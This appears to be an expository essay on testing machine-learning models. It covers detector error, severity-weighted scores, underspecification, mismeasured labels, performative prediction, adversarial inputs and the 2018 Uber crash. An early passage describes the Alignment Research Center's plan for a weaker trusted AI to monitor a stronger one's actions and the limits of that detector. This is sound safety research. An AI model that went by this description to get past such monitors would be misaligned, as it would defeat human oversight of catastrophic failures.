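In Wu and Hilton's experiments, a failure means that the model chose a particular token, which a computer can check perfectly. Deciding whether advice is dangerous requires a judge, and the estimate can be no better than the judge. Suppose one answer in a million is dangerous and an automatic detector wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. It will flag about 101 answers in every million, and 100 of them will be harmless. Importance sampling would estimate the rate of flagged answers more precisely, but that rate would still be about 100 times the rate of dangerous answers.

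Missed failures distort the estimate less, unless the detector misses all failures of some kind. A detector that catches half of the dangerous answers halves the estimate, which hardly matters when the methods themselves are off by a factor of five. But if the detector can never recognise one kind of dangerous answer, the estimate omits that kind entirely, however often it occurs.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about conventional software. Once cheap simulation had made very long tests possible, they argued, the main doubt was whether testers could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the language models they use as judges make mistakes.

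The Alignment Research Center's plan for catastrophic failures is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine the actions that a stronger one proposes. The weaker system would get more time, could question the stronger one and run its own experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. Flagging those cases would make false alarms more common, and the Center notes that if false alarms outnumber real failures, the estimates can no longer separate safe systems from dangerous ones. The Center says it does not currently know how to build a good enough detector, but it has worked on estimation first because it thinks that part of the plan is more likely to fail.

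## The argument that distribution-based testing hides other failures

The methods in the previous sections estimate how often a model fails on some population of inputs. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that relying only on such estimates discourages people from looking for other problems, especially rare but severe failures. They agree that testing under distribution shift is important, but object that it changes the test data and keeps the rest of the method the same.

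### How averages could lead to neglect

Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers usually test a model by counting its errors on a test set, which estimates its error probability.
2. Tests under distribution shift use different data but estimate the same kind of quantity.
3. In this estimate, every example counts equally, whatever the situation and whatever kind of error the model makes.
4. Failures that are rare but severe therefore hardly change the result.
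5. People who judge models by the result have little reason to look for such failures.

The last step needs a different kind of evidence from the first four because it is about how people behave rather than what a score measures. Rostamzadeh and colleagues state this step strongly, writing that this view of testing "actively discourages" the search for other failures.

The argument is that a test score can hide failures because it averages over examples, contexts and kinds of error. If people appear in only a few of the test images, errors on those images have little effect on the score. A model that misses a stop sign loses the same number of points whether or not a cyclist is in the picture. For a self-driving car, misclassifying a pedestrian counts as one error, the same as misclassifying a can on the street. A model with 99% accuracy may therefore have severe weaknesses in the remaining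 1%.

The paper refers to six shortcomings of current practice but has headings for only five. Testers treat all examples as equal and all failures as equal, and they overlook corner cases. They also lack an integrated process and a standard way to report which tests a model passed. The sixth may be the neglect of context, which the paper discusses under its first heading.

The last two headings concern organisation more than statistics. Researchers had developed fairness tests, adversarial examples and simulations by 2021, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues say these remained separate efforts, even for critical systems. Model cards, short documents describing a model and its intended use, mostly reported ordinary test-set results.

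Testing used to be less statistical. The paper cites a 1986 proposal to test language systems on both a random sample of sentences and a set of sentences that word the same meaning differently. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that the field narrowed its testing methods because statistical language processing was so successful in the 1990s.

Their recommendations draw on software engineering, and a later section examines how well that comparison works. They cover three areas:

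- **What to test.** Developers should write tests for corner cases, for effects on different groups of people and for the model's behaviour alongside other components. They should also rate the severity of each failed test to decide what to fix first.
- **How to organise testing.** Developers should plan tests from the start of a project, write down desired behaviour as test cases and involve people with varied perspectives.
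- **What to publish.** Model cards should include fuller results, along with how the developers chose the tests and what any audits found.

The paper presents these as considerations for high-stakes uses, not as a procedure, and includes no experiment on whether teams that follow them find more failures.

### Six assumptions behind an accuracy score

A year later, the same researchers and a fifth co-author made the argument more precise in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). They distinguish between evaluating a learning method and evaluating a model for a particular use. Accuracy on in-distribution data can be a sensible way to compare learning methods, but they argue that anyone who treats it as a measure of fitness for use makes six assumptions. They illustrate these with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries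 in their pantries.

| Assumption | What it means | A question it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only the model's direct effects matter | Did blind people help design the app? |
| Abstractability from context | Inputs, predictions and correct answers describe the situation well enough | Can a person help when the model is uncertain? |
| Input myopia | Once the model has made a prediction, the input no longer matters | Does the app misidentify uncommon groceries more often? |
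| Quantifiability | Each effect is a number, and the numbers can be averaged across people | How much is greater independence worth? |
| Equivalent failures | All errors are equally bad | Could the app confuse foods in a way that endangers someone with an allergy? |
| Test data validity | Accuracy in the test matches accuracy in use | Do the test photographs look like those that blind people take? |

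Together, the assumptions reduce a broad judgement of usefulness to a single percentage. Under input myopia, usefulness depends only on the prediction and the correct answer, and no longer on the input. Quantifiability allows it to be expressed as an average of numbers. Under equivalent failures, each number is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is the accuracy.

Hutchinson and colleagues point out that some tests under distribution shift reject only the last assumption, test data validity. The testers no longer expect the original test data to resemble the data in use, but they still count errors. Some fairness evaluations, for example, reject two other assumptions, input myopia and equivalent failures, by comparing error rates across groups and separating false alarms from missed cases.

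The description doesn't fit every test under distribution shift. Koh and colleagues score some of the WILDS datasets by accuracy in the region or subgroup where the model does worst, so they also reject input myopia.

The assumption about context can matter even when the model's answers are good. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers test systems that write text, describes a study of language models answering health queries. The models did well when given a written scenario or talking to a simulated user, but much worse with real people, who often communicated in a confused way. A tester could call the difference between written scenarios and real messages a distribution shift, but a fixed set of messages cannot fully reproduce the conversation, because what people write next depends on the model's earlier replies.

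### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose two driving models each classify 10,000 street photographs and make 100 errors. All of Model A's errors are minor, such as mistaking a can for a bottle. Model B makes 90 minor errors and fails to recognise a pedestrian in 10 photographs. Both models have an error rate of 1%.

We can now assign each minor error a harm of 1 and each missed pedestrian a harm of 1,000. The second number is arbitrary, but almost everyone would agree that it should be much larger than the first.

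| | Minor errors | Missed pedestrians | Error rate | Average harm per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 1% | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 1% | (90 + 10 × 1,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1.009 |

By this measure, Model B is about 100 times as harmful. If both models came from the same training procedure, this would be an example of underspecification, which the next section covers.

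The harm score is much less certain than the error rate. For 100 errors in 10,000 photographs, the 95% Wilson interval is about 82 to 121 errors per 10,000. For ten missed pedestrians, it is about 5.4 to 18.4 per 10,000. Those ten misses account for 99% of Model B's total harm, so its true average harm could be from about 0.55 to 1.85.

Model A's score is even less certain in relative terms. It missed no pedestrians in 10,000 photographs, but by the 3/n rule from the previous section, its true miss rate could be as high as about three in 10,000. Its average harm could therefore be as high as 0.31, or 31 times the estimate.

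Model B still appears to be worse. If both models were equally likely to miss pedestrians, the probability that one of them would make all ten misses would be about 0.2%. With three misses instead of ten, it would be 25%, and the test would provide little evidence of a difference. Weighting errors by harm can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in accuracy, but it makes the score depend on a few cases.

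A larger random sample would help, but estimating Model B's rate of missed pedestrians to within about 20% takes around 100 misses, or 100,000 photographs at the observed rate. Collecting photographs of pedestrians on purpose is more efficient. If pedestrians appear in 2% of street photographs, Model B missed ten out of 200 pedestrian photographs, or 5%. A set of 2,000 pedestrian photographs would produce about 100 misses, and multiplying the miss rate by 2% would give the rate for all street photographs. Testers can therefore concentrate on severe cases and still estimate an average over the reference distribution, as long as they know how common those cases are.

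### Writing severity into the loss

The example shows that using a reference distribution doesn't require treating all errors as equal. The error probability does so only because of its 0-or-1 loss. A tester can replace that loss with a cost that depends on the prediction, the correct answer and the input:

expected harm = E[cost(f(X), Y, X)].

Including the input X lets the harm assigned to an error depend on the situation, so missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road can count for more than missing one on the pavement. A tester who worries about unequal treatment can also calculate the expected harm separately for each group of people. The third step of the argument, that every example and error counts equally, is therefore true of accuracy but not of every average over a distribution.

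Developers can also use severity in training. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, arrange an image classifier's categories in a tree and split each probability into steps. For example,

P(husky) = P(animal) × P(dog, given animal) × P(husky, given dog).

The training loss sums the penalties for each step, with smaller weights for steps further from the root of the tree, so mistaking a husky for another dog is penalised less than mistaking it for a lorry. Giving all steps the same weight produces the ordinary loss.

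A rough moral judgement of how harmful each type of error is is often enough to choose between models. Suppose Model C makes 300 minor errors and misses no pedestrians. Model B's total harm is 90 + 10w, where w is the harm of a missed pedestrian relative to a minor error, so Model B is worse than Model C whenever w is greater than 21. People who disagree about whether w should be 1,000 or 10,000 can still agree to use Model C.

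Severity alone is also a poor guide to which failures a developer should fix first. Suppose one fault causes 1,000 units of harm once in a billion trips, and another causes 10 units once in a thousand trips. The second fault does 10,000 times as much harm per trip, but ranking by severity alone would put the first one ahead. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend using severity to set priorities, but to do this well, developers need some idea of how often each failure will happen in use, so they have to assume something about the distribution.

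Hutchinson and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. When different harms can be measured on the same scale, they recommend a cost matrix, which assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and correct answer. Otherwise, testers should report the harms separately. A report could list 100 minor errors and no missed pedestrians for Model A, and 90 minor errors and ten missed pedestrians for Model B. Readers could then see the difference without agreeing on how to weight the two kinds of error.

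They also deny attacking a straw man who relies only on accuracy, arguing that even sophisticated evaluations usually make some of the six assumptions. Testers could include costs, but that does not show that they do, and the most common scores in the survey were mostly insensitive to the type of error.

Another reply is that weighting a failure by its harm only affects the score if the failure appears in the test. If none of the 10,000 photographs shows a person lying in the road, no weight for missing such a person can change the score. Someone first has to think of the case or find it by searching. The frequency of a very rare failure is also hard to estimate and can rise sharply under shift, as the previous section explained. A low estimate of expected harm is therefore weak evidence that a model has no dangerous corner cases.

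Studies of severity in image classification often report the average severity per mistake, which can fall when a model makes more mistakes. If Model B made 100 additional minor errors, its average severity would fall from about 101 to 51, although its total harm would increase. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that, with some settings, training that used the category tree lowered average severity largely by adding many mild mistakes.

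*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports a similar problem on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Several other methods had a lower average severity per mistake than the paper's method, even though the paper's method made fewer mistakes, or about as many, at every level of severity. Average harm per photograph avoids this problem because an extra mistake can only raise it.

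### Whether more accurate models make less severe errors

Accuracy treats all errors equally, but it could still be a useful guide to severe errors if they become rarer at least as fast as other errors. The best evidence on whether they do comes from ImageNet, and the main studies seem to disagree.

Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the category tree one has to go from the correct answer to reach a category that also includes the prediction. By this measure, confusing two breeds of dog is less severe than confusing a dog with a lorry. Among well-known networks up to 2019, newer ones made far fewer mistakes, but each mistake was about as likely to be severe as one made by an older network. Severe mistakes still became less common, because there were fewer mistakes overall.

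Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 962 models. They first discounted apparent errors that were due to problems with the labels, then set aside minor errors, such as confusing two similar categories, and errors they could explain by an unusual object or a misleading association. They counted the rest as severe. The share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose, and for man-made objects it fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed about 93%.

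Label problems may account for much of the disagreement. One ImageNet photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence, but its only label is "ox". The prediction "barn" would match something in the picture, but a tree-based measure would count it as a serious mistake because barns and oxen are far apart in the tree. Peychev and colleagues found that missing labels explained a growing share of apparent errors as models improved, up to 60%. Measured severity in the earlier study could therefore have stayed level while the share of truly severe mistakes fell.

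Human judgements also suggest progress. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), people checked model answers that didn't match the labels and found fewer clear mistakes among more accurate models. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an expert panel judged how severe each mistake was. The panel rated labelling dough as a jigsaw puzzle a major mistake, and confusing two similar dog breeds a minor one.

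Peychev and colleagues based their automatic categories on that panel's work. For one model, their program assigned the same category as the panel to only 231 of the 378 errors the panel had explained. It classified another 62 of these errors as severe, so it tended to be cautious. Its results for any single error are not very reliable.

Two of their findings support the concern about corner cases. Performance on unusual examples, such as a whistle that a model mistook for perfume, was not strongly related to overall accuracy. However, the researchers counted only images that leading models had got wrong, which may have weakened the relation. Misleading associations also explained a larger share of errors on man-made objects as accuracy rose, reaching 15% for the best models.

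All of these studies also measure severity by how surprising or far-fetched an error looks, which may differ from the harm it does. Confusing two similar jars of sauce would count as minor even if only one contained peanuts. The ImageNet results make it less likely that rising accuracy hides a growing number of absurd errors, but they provide little evidence about dangerous ones.

Accuracy under shift can also be misleading about specific weaknesses. Salaudeen and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on large parts of shifted test sets. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues challenge the assumption that out-of-distribution tests reflect likely failures in use. They compare the results of such tests with direct measurements of how much question-answering models rely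 on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it appears close to words from the question.

### Does counting errors cause the neglect?

The final step of the argument is that people overlook severe failures because of how they test. The main evidence about testing practice in 2021 comes from Hutchinson and colleagues, who randomly selected 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of these papers, 195 evaluated a model.

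| What the papers reported | Language (97 papers) | Vision and medical imaging (98 papers) | All (195 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on in-distribution test data | 78 | 97 | 175 |
| Results on other test data | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars or another measure of variation | 10 | 16 | 26 |

At least 33 papers used both types of test data. Few papers broke their results down by subgroup, and none of them included a fairness analysis. Fewer than 53 papers may have tested under distribution shift, because the researchers also counted comparisons with hand-made word lists and human reference translations as "other" data.

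The survey supports the claim that evaluations were narrow, but it gives much less evidence about the cause. Of the 195 papers, 142 reported no results on data from outside the training distribution, so testing under shift is unlikely to have distracted their authors from severe failures. If error rates did distract them, those rates came mostly from ordinary tests. The survey also doesn't show whether papers that tested under shift discussed severe failures less than the others did.

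Liao, Taori and colleagues make the causal claim more directly in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021). They reviewed 107 papers on problems with evaluation and concluded that benchmarks which leave out efficiency, privacy and fairness play a big role in discouraging researchers from working on them. They based this conclusion on earlier critiques, not on a comparison of researchers with different incentives. In their own sample of 103 papers, researchers used an average of 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics, which again shows that evaluation is narrow.

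For example, ImageNet's annual competition originally included a "hierarchical error", which gave larger penalties for answers further from the correct one in the category tree. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers stopped using it from 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as two simpler error rates. Bertinetto and colleagues say that interest in such measures then declined, especially after AlexNet's celebrated results were reported using only the simpler error rates.

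The organisers' decision to drop the hierarchical error fits the idea that one score can crowd out another. They dropped it because they wanted to rank the entries, and a simpler score gave the same ranking. They were not choosing distribution-based testing over other kinds, since the hierarchical error was also an average over the same test images. But a ranking can hide how bad the errors are. If every entry's errors were equally absurd, both scores would still put the entry with the fewest errors first.

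More recent evidence suggests that treating errors as equal isn't limited to tests that sample randomly from a reference distribution. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, while 55.2% deliberately chose at least some questions to cover particular parts of a task. Yet 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, which marks each answer as right or wrong, and 40.7% used no other type of score.

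Many designers had therefore moved away from random samples but still weighted every error equally. This weakens the claim that distributions are to blame, though it is consistent with a broader claim about the convenience of simple scores. The deliberate selection of questions also shows that designers sometimes look for particular weaknesses. However, the review's categories require judgement, and two reviewers who classified the same papers agreed only moderately (average κ = 0.52).

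Statistical reporting does not seem to have improved much. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the earlier survey, 16% reported significance and 13% reported error bars, so between 16% and 29% did at least one. The two surveys cover different kinds of papers, so a trend is hard to establish. Norms may be changing, since the author checklist in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) has an item on whether a paper reports error bars or similar information. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that a difference reported without uncertainty estimates is not necessarily noise.

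Researchers' incentives are a plausible rival explanation. A team that never intends to release its model has little need to know how much harm its errors would do. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026), a review of language technology for education, found that 79.4% of the papers it covered described systems or models that never reached real users, and 9.8% reported genuine deployment. The papers on undeployed systems rarely discussed the risks of using those systems in practice. *NLG Evaluation* likewise finds very little research on the real-world effects of systems that write text. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives among nine problems with AI benchmarks.

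Incentives and the use of error rates could also reinforce each other. If conferences reward high scores, researchers have reason to prefer tests that produce a single score, and those tests make high scores easier to reward. Testing without a reference distribution would not change that incentive, because researchers can also compete for the highest pass rate on a list of corner cases.

More research on one kind of testing also does not necessarily mean less on another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) counted 619 experiments on generalisation in 449 language-processing papers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues themselves cite growing work on fairness, adversarial examples and behavioural tests from the same period. They could reply that most developers still treated this work as optional, but that is weaker than the claim that one kind of testing discouraged the others.

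A direct test would compare similar teams that judge their models by different scores, or ask developers which failures they looked for and why. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that their survey relies on published papers and call for more studies of the people who do this work. Companies may test for severe failures without publishing the results, and a survey of papers would miss those tests.

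## Failures whose cause is not a change in distribution

A change in distribution is not responsible for a failure that would remain if the test data and the data in use came from exactly the same distribution. Model B in the previous section, for example, would still miss pedestrians at about the same rate.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 ways machine learning systems fail, 11 of which involve an attacker. Distributional shift is one of the other six, but some of the remaining five, such as trouble with noisy or tilted images, often involve a shift too. The list doesn't include how often each failure happens, so it can't show that shift is a minor cause in practice.

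### Underspecification

Many models may fit the same training data equally well, and which one training produces depends partly on things unrelated to the task, such as the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently in use.

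One of their examples is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only that difference. If it is 0.1, then β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both fit the data. But the first pair implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%.

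In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying only the random elements of its final training stage. They tested both sets on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the most heavily damaged images in ImageNet-C, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

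| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.3) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. If their scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, most lie between 15% and 24.5%. A developer could not have picked out the better copies by their accuracy on ordinary photographs, because it had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the damaged images.

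All 50 copies of the model classify about 76% of ordinary photographs correctly, so their poor results on pixelated images do depend on a shift. But the shift can't explain why one copy scores 15% on the pixelated images and another scores 24%, since both classified the same images. That difference arose in training and became visible when the copies were tested on pixelated images.

The average copy also lost 56 points on pixelated images, and changing the seed shifts that loss by only a few points either way. Underspecification therefore explains the differences between copies much better than it explains the drop they share. Its full effect may be larger, because changing the seed produces only some of the models that would have fitted equally well.

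D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure. In one case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict cancer on the training distribution, so the most accurate model for that distribution has to use it, and retraining with a new seed would not help. With underspecification, there may be another model that is just as accurate on the ordinary test and performs better under shift.

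The seed can affect a model's answers even without a distribution shift. On average, two of the ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary test photographs. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, but which photographs each copy got wrong depended partly on chance. As with Models A and B, one copy's mistakes could be more dangerous than another's.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type on an ordinary test set. For three of the four types they analysed, chance could easily explain the variation between copies. For the fourth, which made up about a fifth of the test set, the p-value was 0.03. With four comparisons, a value that low would turn up by chance more than one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of a real difference between copies. If the difference is real, the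 chance of a correct diagnosis for patients with that skin type depends partly on the random seed used in training, even in the population on which the developer tested the model.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

A model can also predict its labels accurately and still fail if the labels measure something other than what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The extra care was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care the following year.

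The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

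The reason is that Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than the care of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Predicting cost perfectly would not have solved the problem. Suppose a White patient with four illnesses will cost $40,000 next year and a Black patient with five will cost $38,000. An algorithm that predicts both figures exactly has no error, but it ranks the healthier patient first. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

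They also trained three new algorithms on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
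| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The split was random, so the training and test patients came from the same distribution, but the choice of label still nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. The algorithm could fail without any change in the patients between training and use, although someone could call the difference between cost and need a concept shift.

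Average errors over a reference distribution can still be useful despite this failure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the same scores with a different outcome. The tester chooses what counts as the correct answer Y when defining the error probability, and here the industry had chosen badly. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes the general issue as construct validity, which means whether a measurement captures the intended concept.

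The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need. People who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the true gap may be larger. Blood tests and blood pressure readings were consistent with the diagnoses, showing more severe diabetes and hypertension among Black patients with the same scores.

The hospital's doctors had some say over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the label corrected far more of it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

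### Predictions that change the data

Ordinary training and testing, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out, assume that no model's predictions can affect the process that produces the data. This is often false when people act on predictions. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, review the research on such cases. If θ is a model, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from putting it into use. The model's performative risk is

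PR(θ) = average loss of θ on cases drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this definition, because replacing it changes both the answers and the cases on which they are scored.

Suppose a navigation app predicts how long the drive down a side road will take after a concert, and a low prediction attracts more drivers. If the app predicts p minutes, the drive takes 30 − p/2 minutes. The drive took 10 minutes in the old data, so a model that predicts 10 has no error in testing. When the app shows that prediction to drivers, the road fills up and the drive takes 25 minutes. Retraining on the new data raises the prediction to 25, so fewer drivers take the road and the drive takes 17.5 minutes. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, the only prediction that matches the resulting drive time.

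A model is performatively stable if, on the data its own use produces, no other model would do better, as with the prediction of 20 minutes. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. These can be different models. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default at an ordinary interest rate and a 30% chance at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever the predicted risk is above 20%. Predictions of 10% and 30% would then each be correct, so both are stable. With squared error as the loss, the first has a performative risk of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the second 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the first is optimal.

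Now suppose the high rate causes 99% of borrowers to default. Predicting a 99% chance of default has a risk of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which makes it the optimal prediction even though it leads almost every borrower to default. A low performative risk therefore means that outcomes are predictable, even if they are bad.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this kind of feedback made published economic forecasts invalid. Later scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, as in the traffic example. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

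A high error rate can be a sign of success. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so they can help those students. If the help works, the students graduate, and the warnings count as errors when they are later checked against the records.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a distribution shift, and it literally is one. Test data drawn from D(θ) would have revealed the navigation app's error. But a larger or more careful sample taken before launch could not have, because the app itself caused the change. Each candidate model has its own reference distribution, which the developer can't determine without deploying the model or knowing how people will react to it.

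Data collected after launch can also mislead, because people may react to a model's predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well results from one group, such as an app's existing users, carry over to everyone who might use it when both groups react. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false.

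### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Kehrenberg and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a special case of performative prediction, since the attacker's inputs depend on the model. But an attacker chooses inputs because the model fails on them. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer from normal to abnormal by adding noise to an X-ray. An attacker needs no special access to do this and can send the altered image as any other user would.

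Developers sometimes test a model on images with random noise, such as those in ImageNet-C. A low error rate on these images is weak evidence that the model is safe against an attacker. Consider a simple classifier that multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has a total of 500. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 1 typically changes the total by about 100, so the answer almost always stays the same. An attacker who knows the multipliers can choose the direction of each change so that every one lowers the total, which falls by 10,000 and changes the answer.

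Suppose random noise raises or lowers each pixel by 1, with equal probability. Most of the changes cancel out, and the total moves by a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The answer becomes wrong only if the total falls by more than 500, or five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million attempts. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the total. Moving each one by just over 0.05, about a twentieth as much as the noise does, lowers the total by more than 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 and always changes the answer.

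The noise test is still informative. If one random change in 1,000 causes an error, an attacker guessing at random can expect to find one after about 1,000 tries. For a classifier this simple, the error rate under noise also determines how large an attack has to be, but that size changes much more slowly than the error rate. If the photograph's total were 200, noise would cause errors 2.3% of the time, and an attacker would need to move each pixel by 0.02. Raising the total to 500 makes errors under noise about 80,000 times rarer, but the attacker's changes only have to be 2.5 times as large. Real networks are not linear, so the figures for them will differ.

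A tester can include the attacker in the definition of an error:

adversarial error = P(some allowed change δ makes f(X + δ) ≠ Y).

In adversarial testing, the photographs X still come from a reference distribution, but each one counts as an error if any allowed change to it would make the model misclassify it. The tester has to decide which changes to allow and then search for harmful ones, which may exist even if the search finds none.

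Testers also have to repeat the search for adversarial inputs for each model. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network and found a small shift in the inputs that tripled the error of one trained copy but barely affected another copy with the same error on ordinary inputs. A fixed set of adversarial inputs made for one model can therefore make a different model look safer than it is.

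Some attacks cause no wrong answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who copied a commercially hosted credit-risk model within ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries. Every answer could have been correct, and the queries could have come from the reference distribution. No error rate would detect this failure, because the harm comes from what the answers reveal about the model.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

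On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

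| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
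| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | A one-second block on braking began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The block ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator began to steer |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for jaywalkers.

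Uber had added the one-second block because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After the block, the system would use its maximum braking only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. That is a best case, since the system also limited how quickly braking could build up.

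Two other safeguards failed. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The human operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

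It is unclear whether the crash would have happened if the test data had matched the road. Jaywalkers were not new to the route. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and operators, whose training covered jaywalkers, told investigators that they met them routinely. The classifier may still have had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night. With more, it might have recognised the woman as a pedestrian throughout, and the system could then have predicted her path from her movement.

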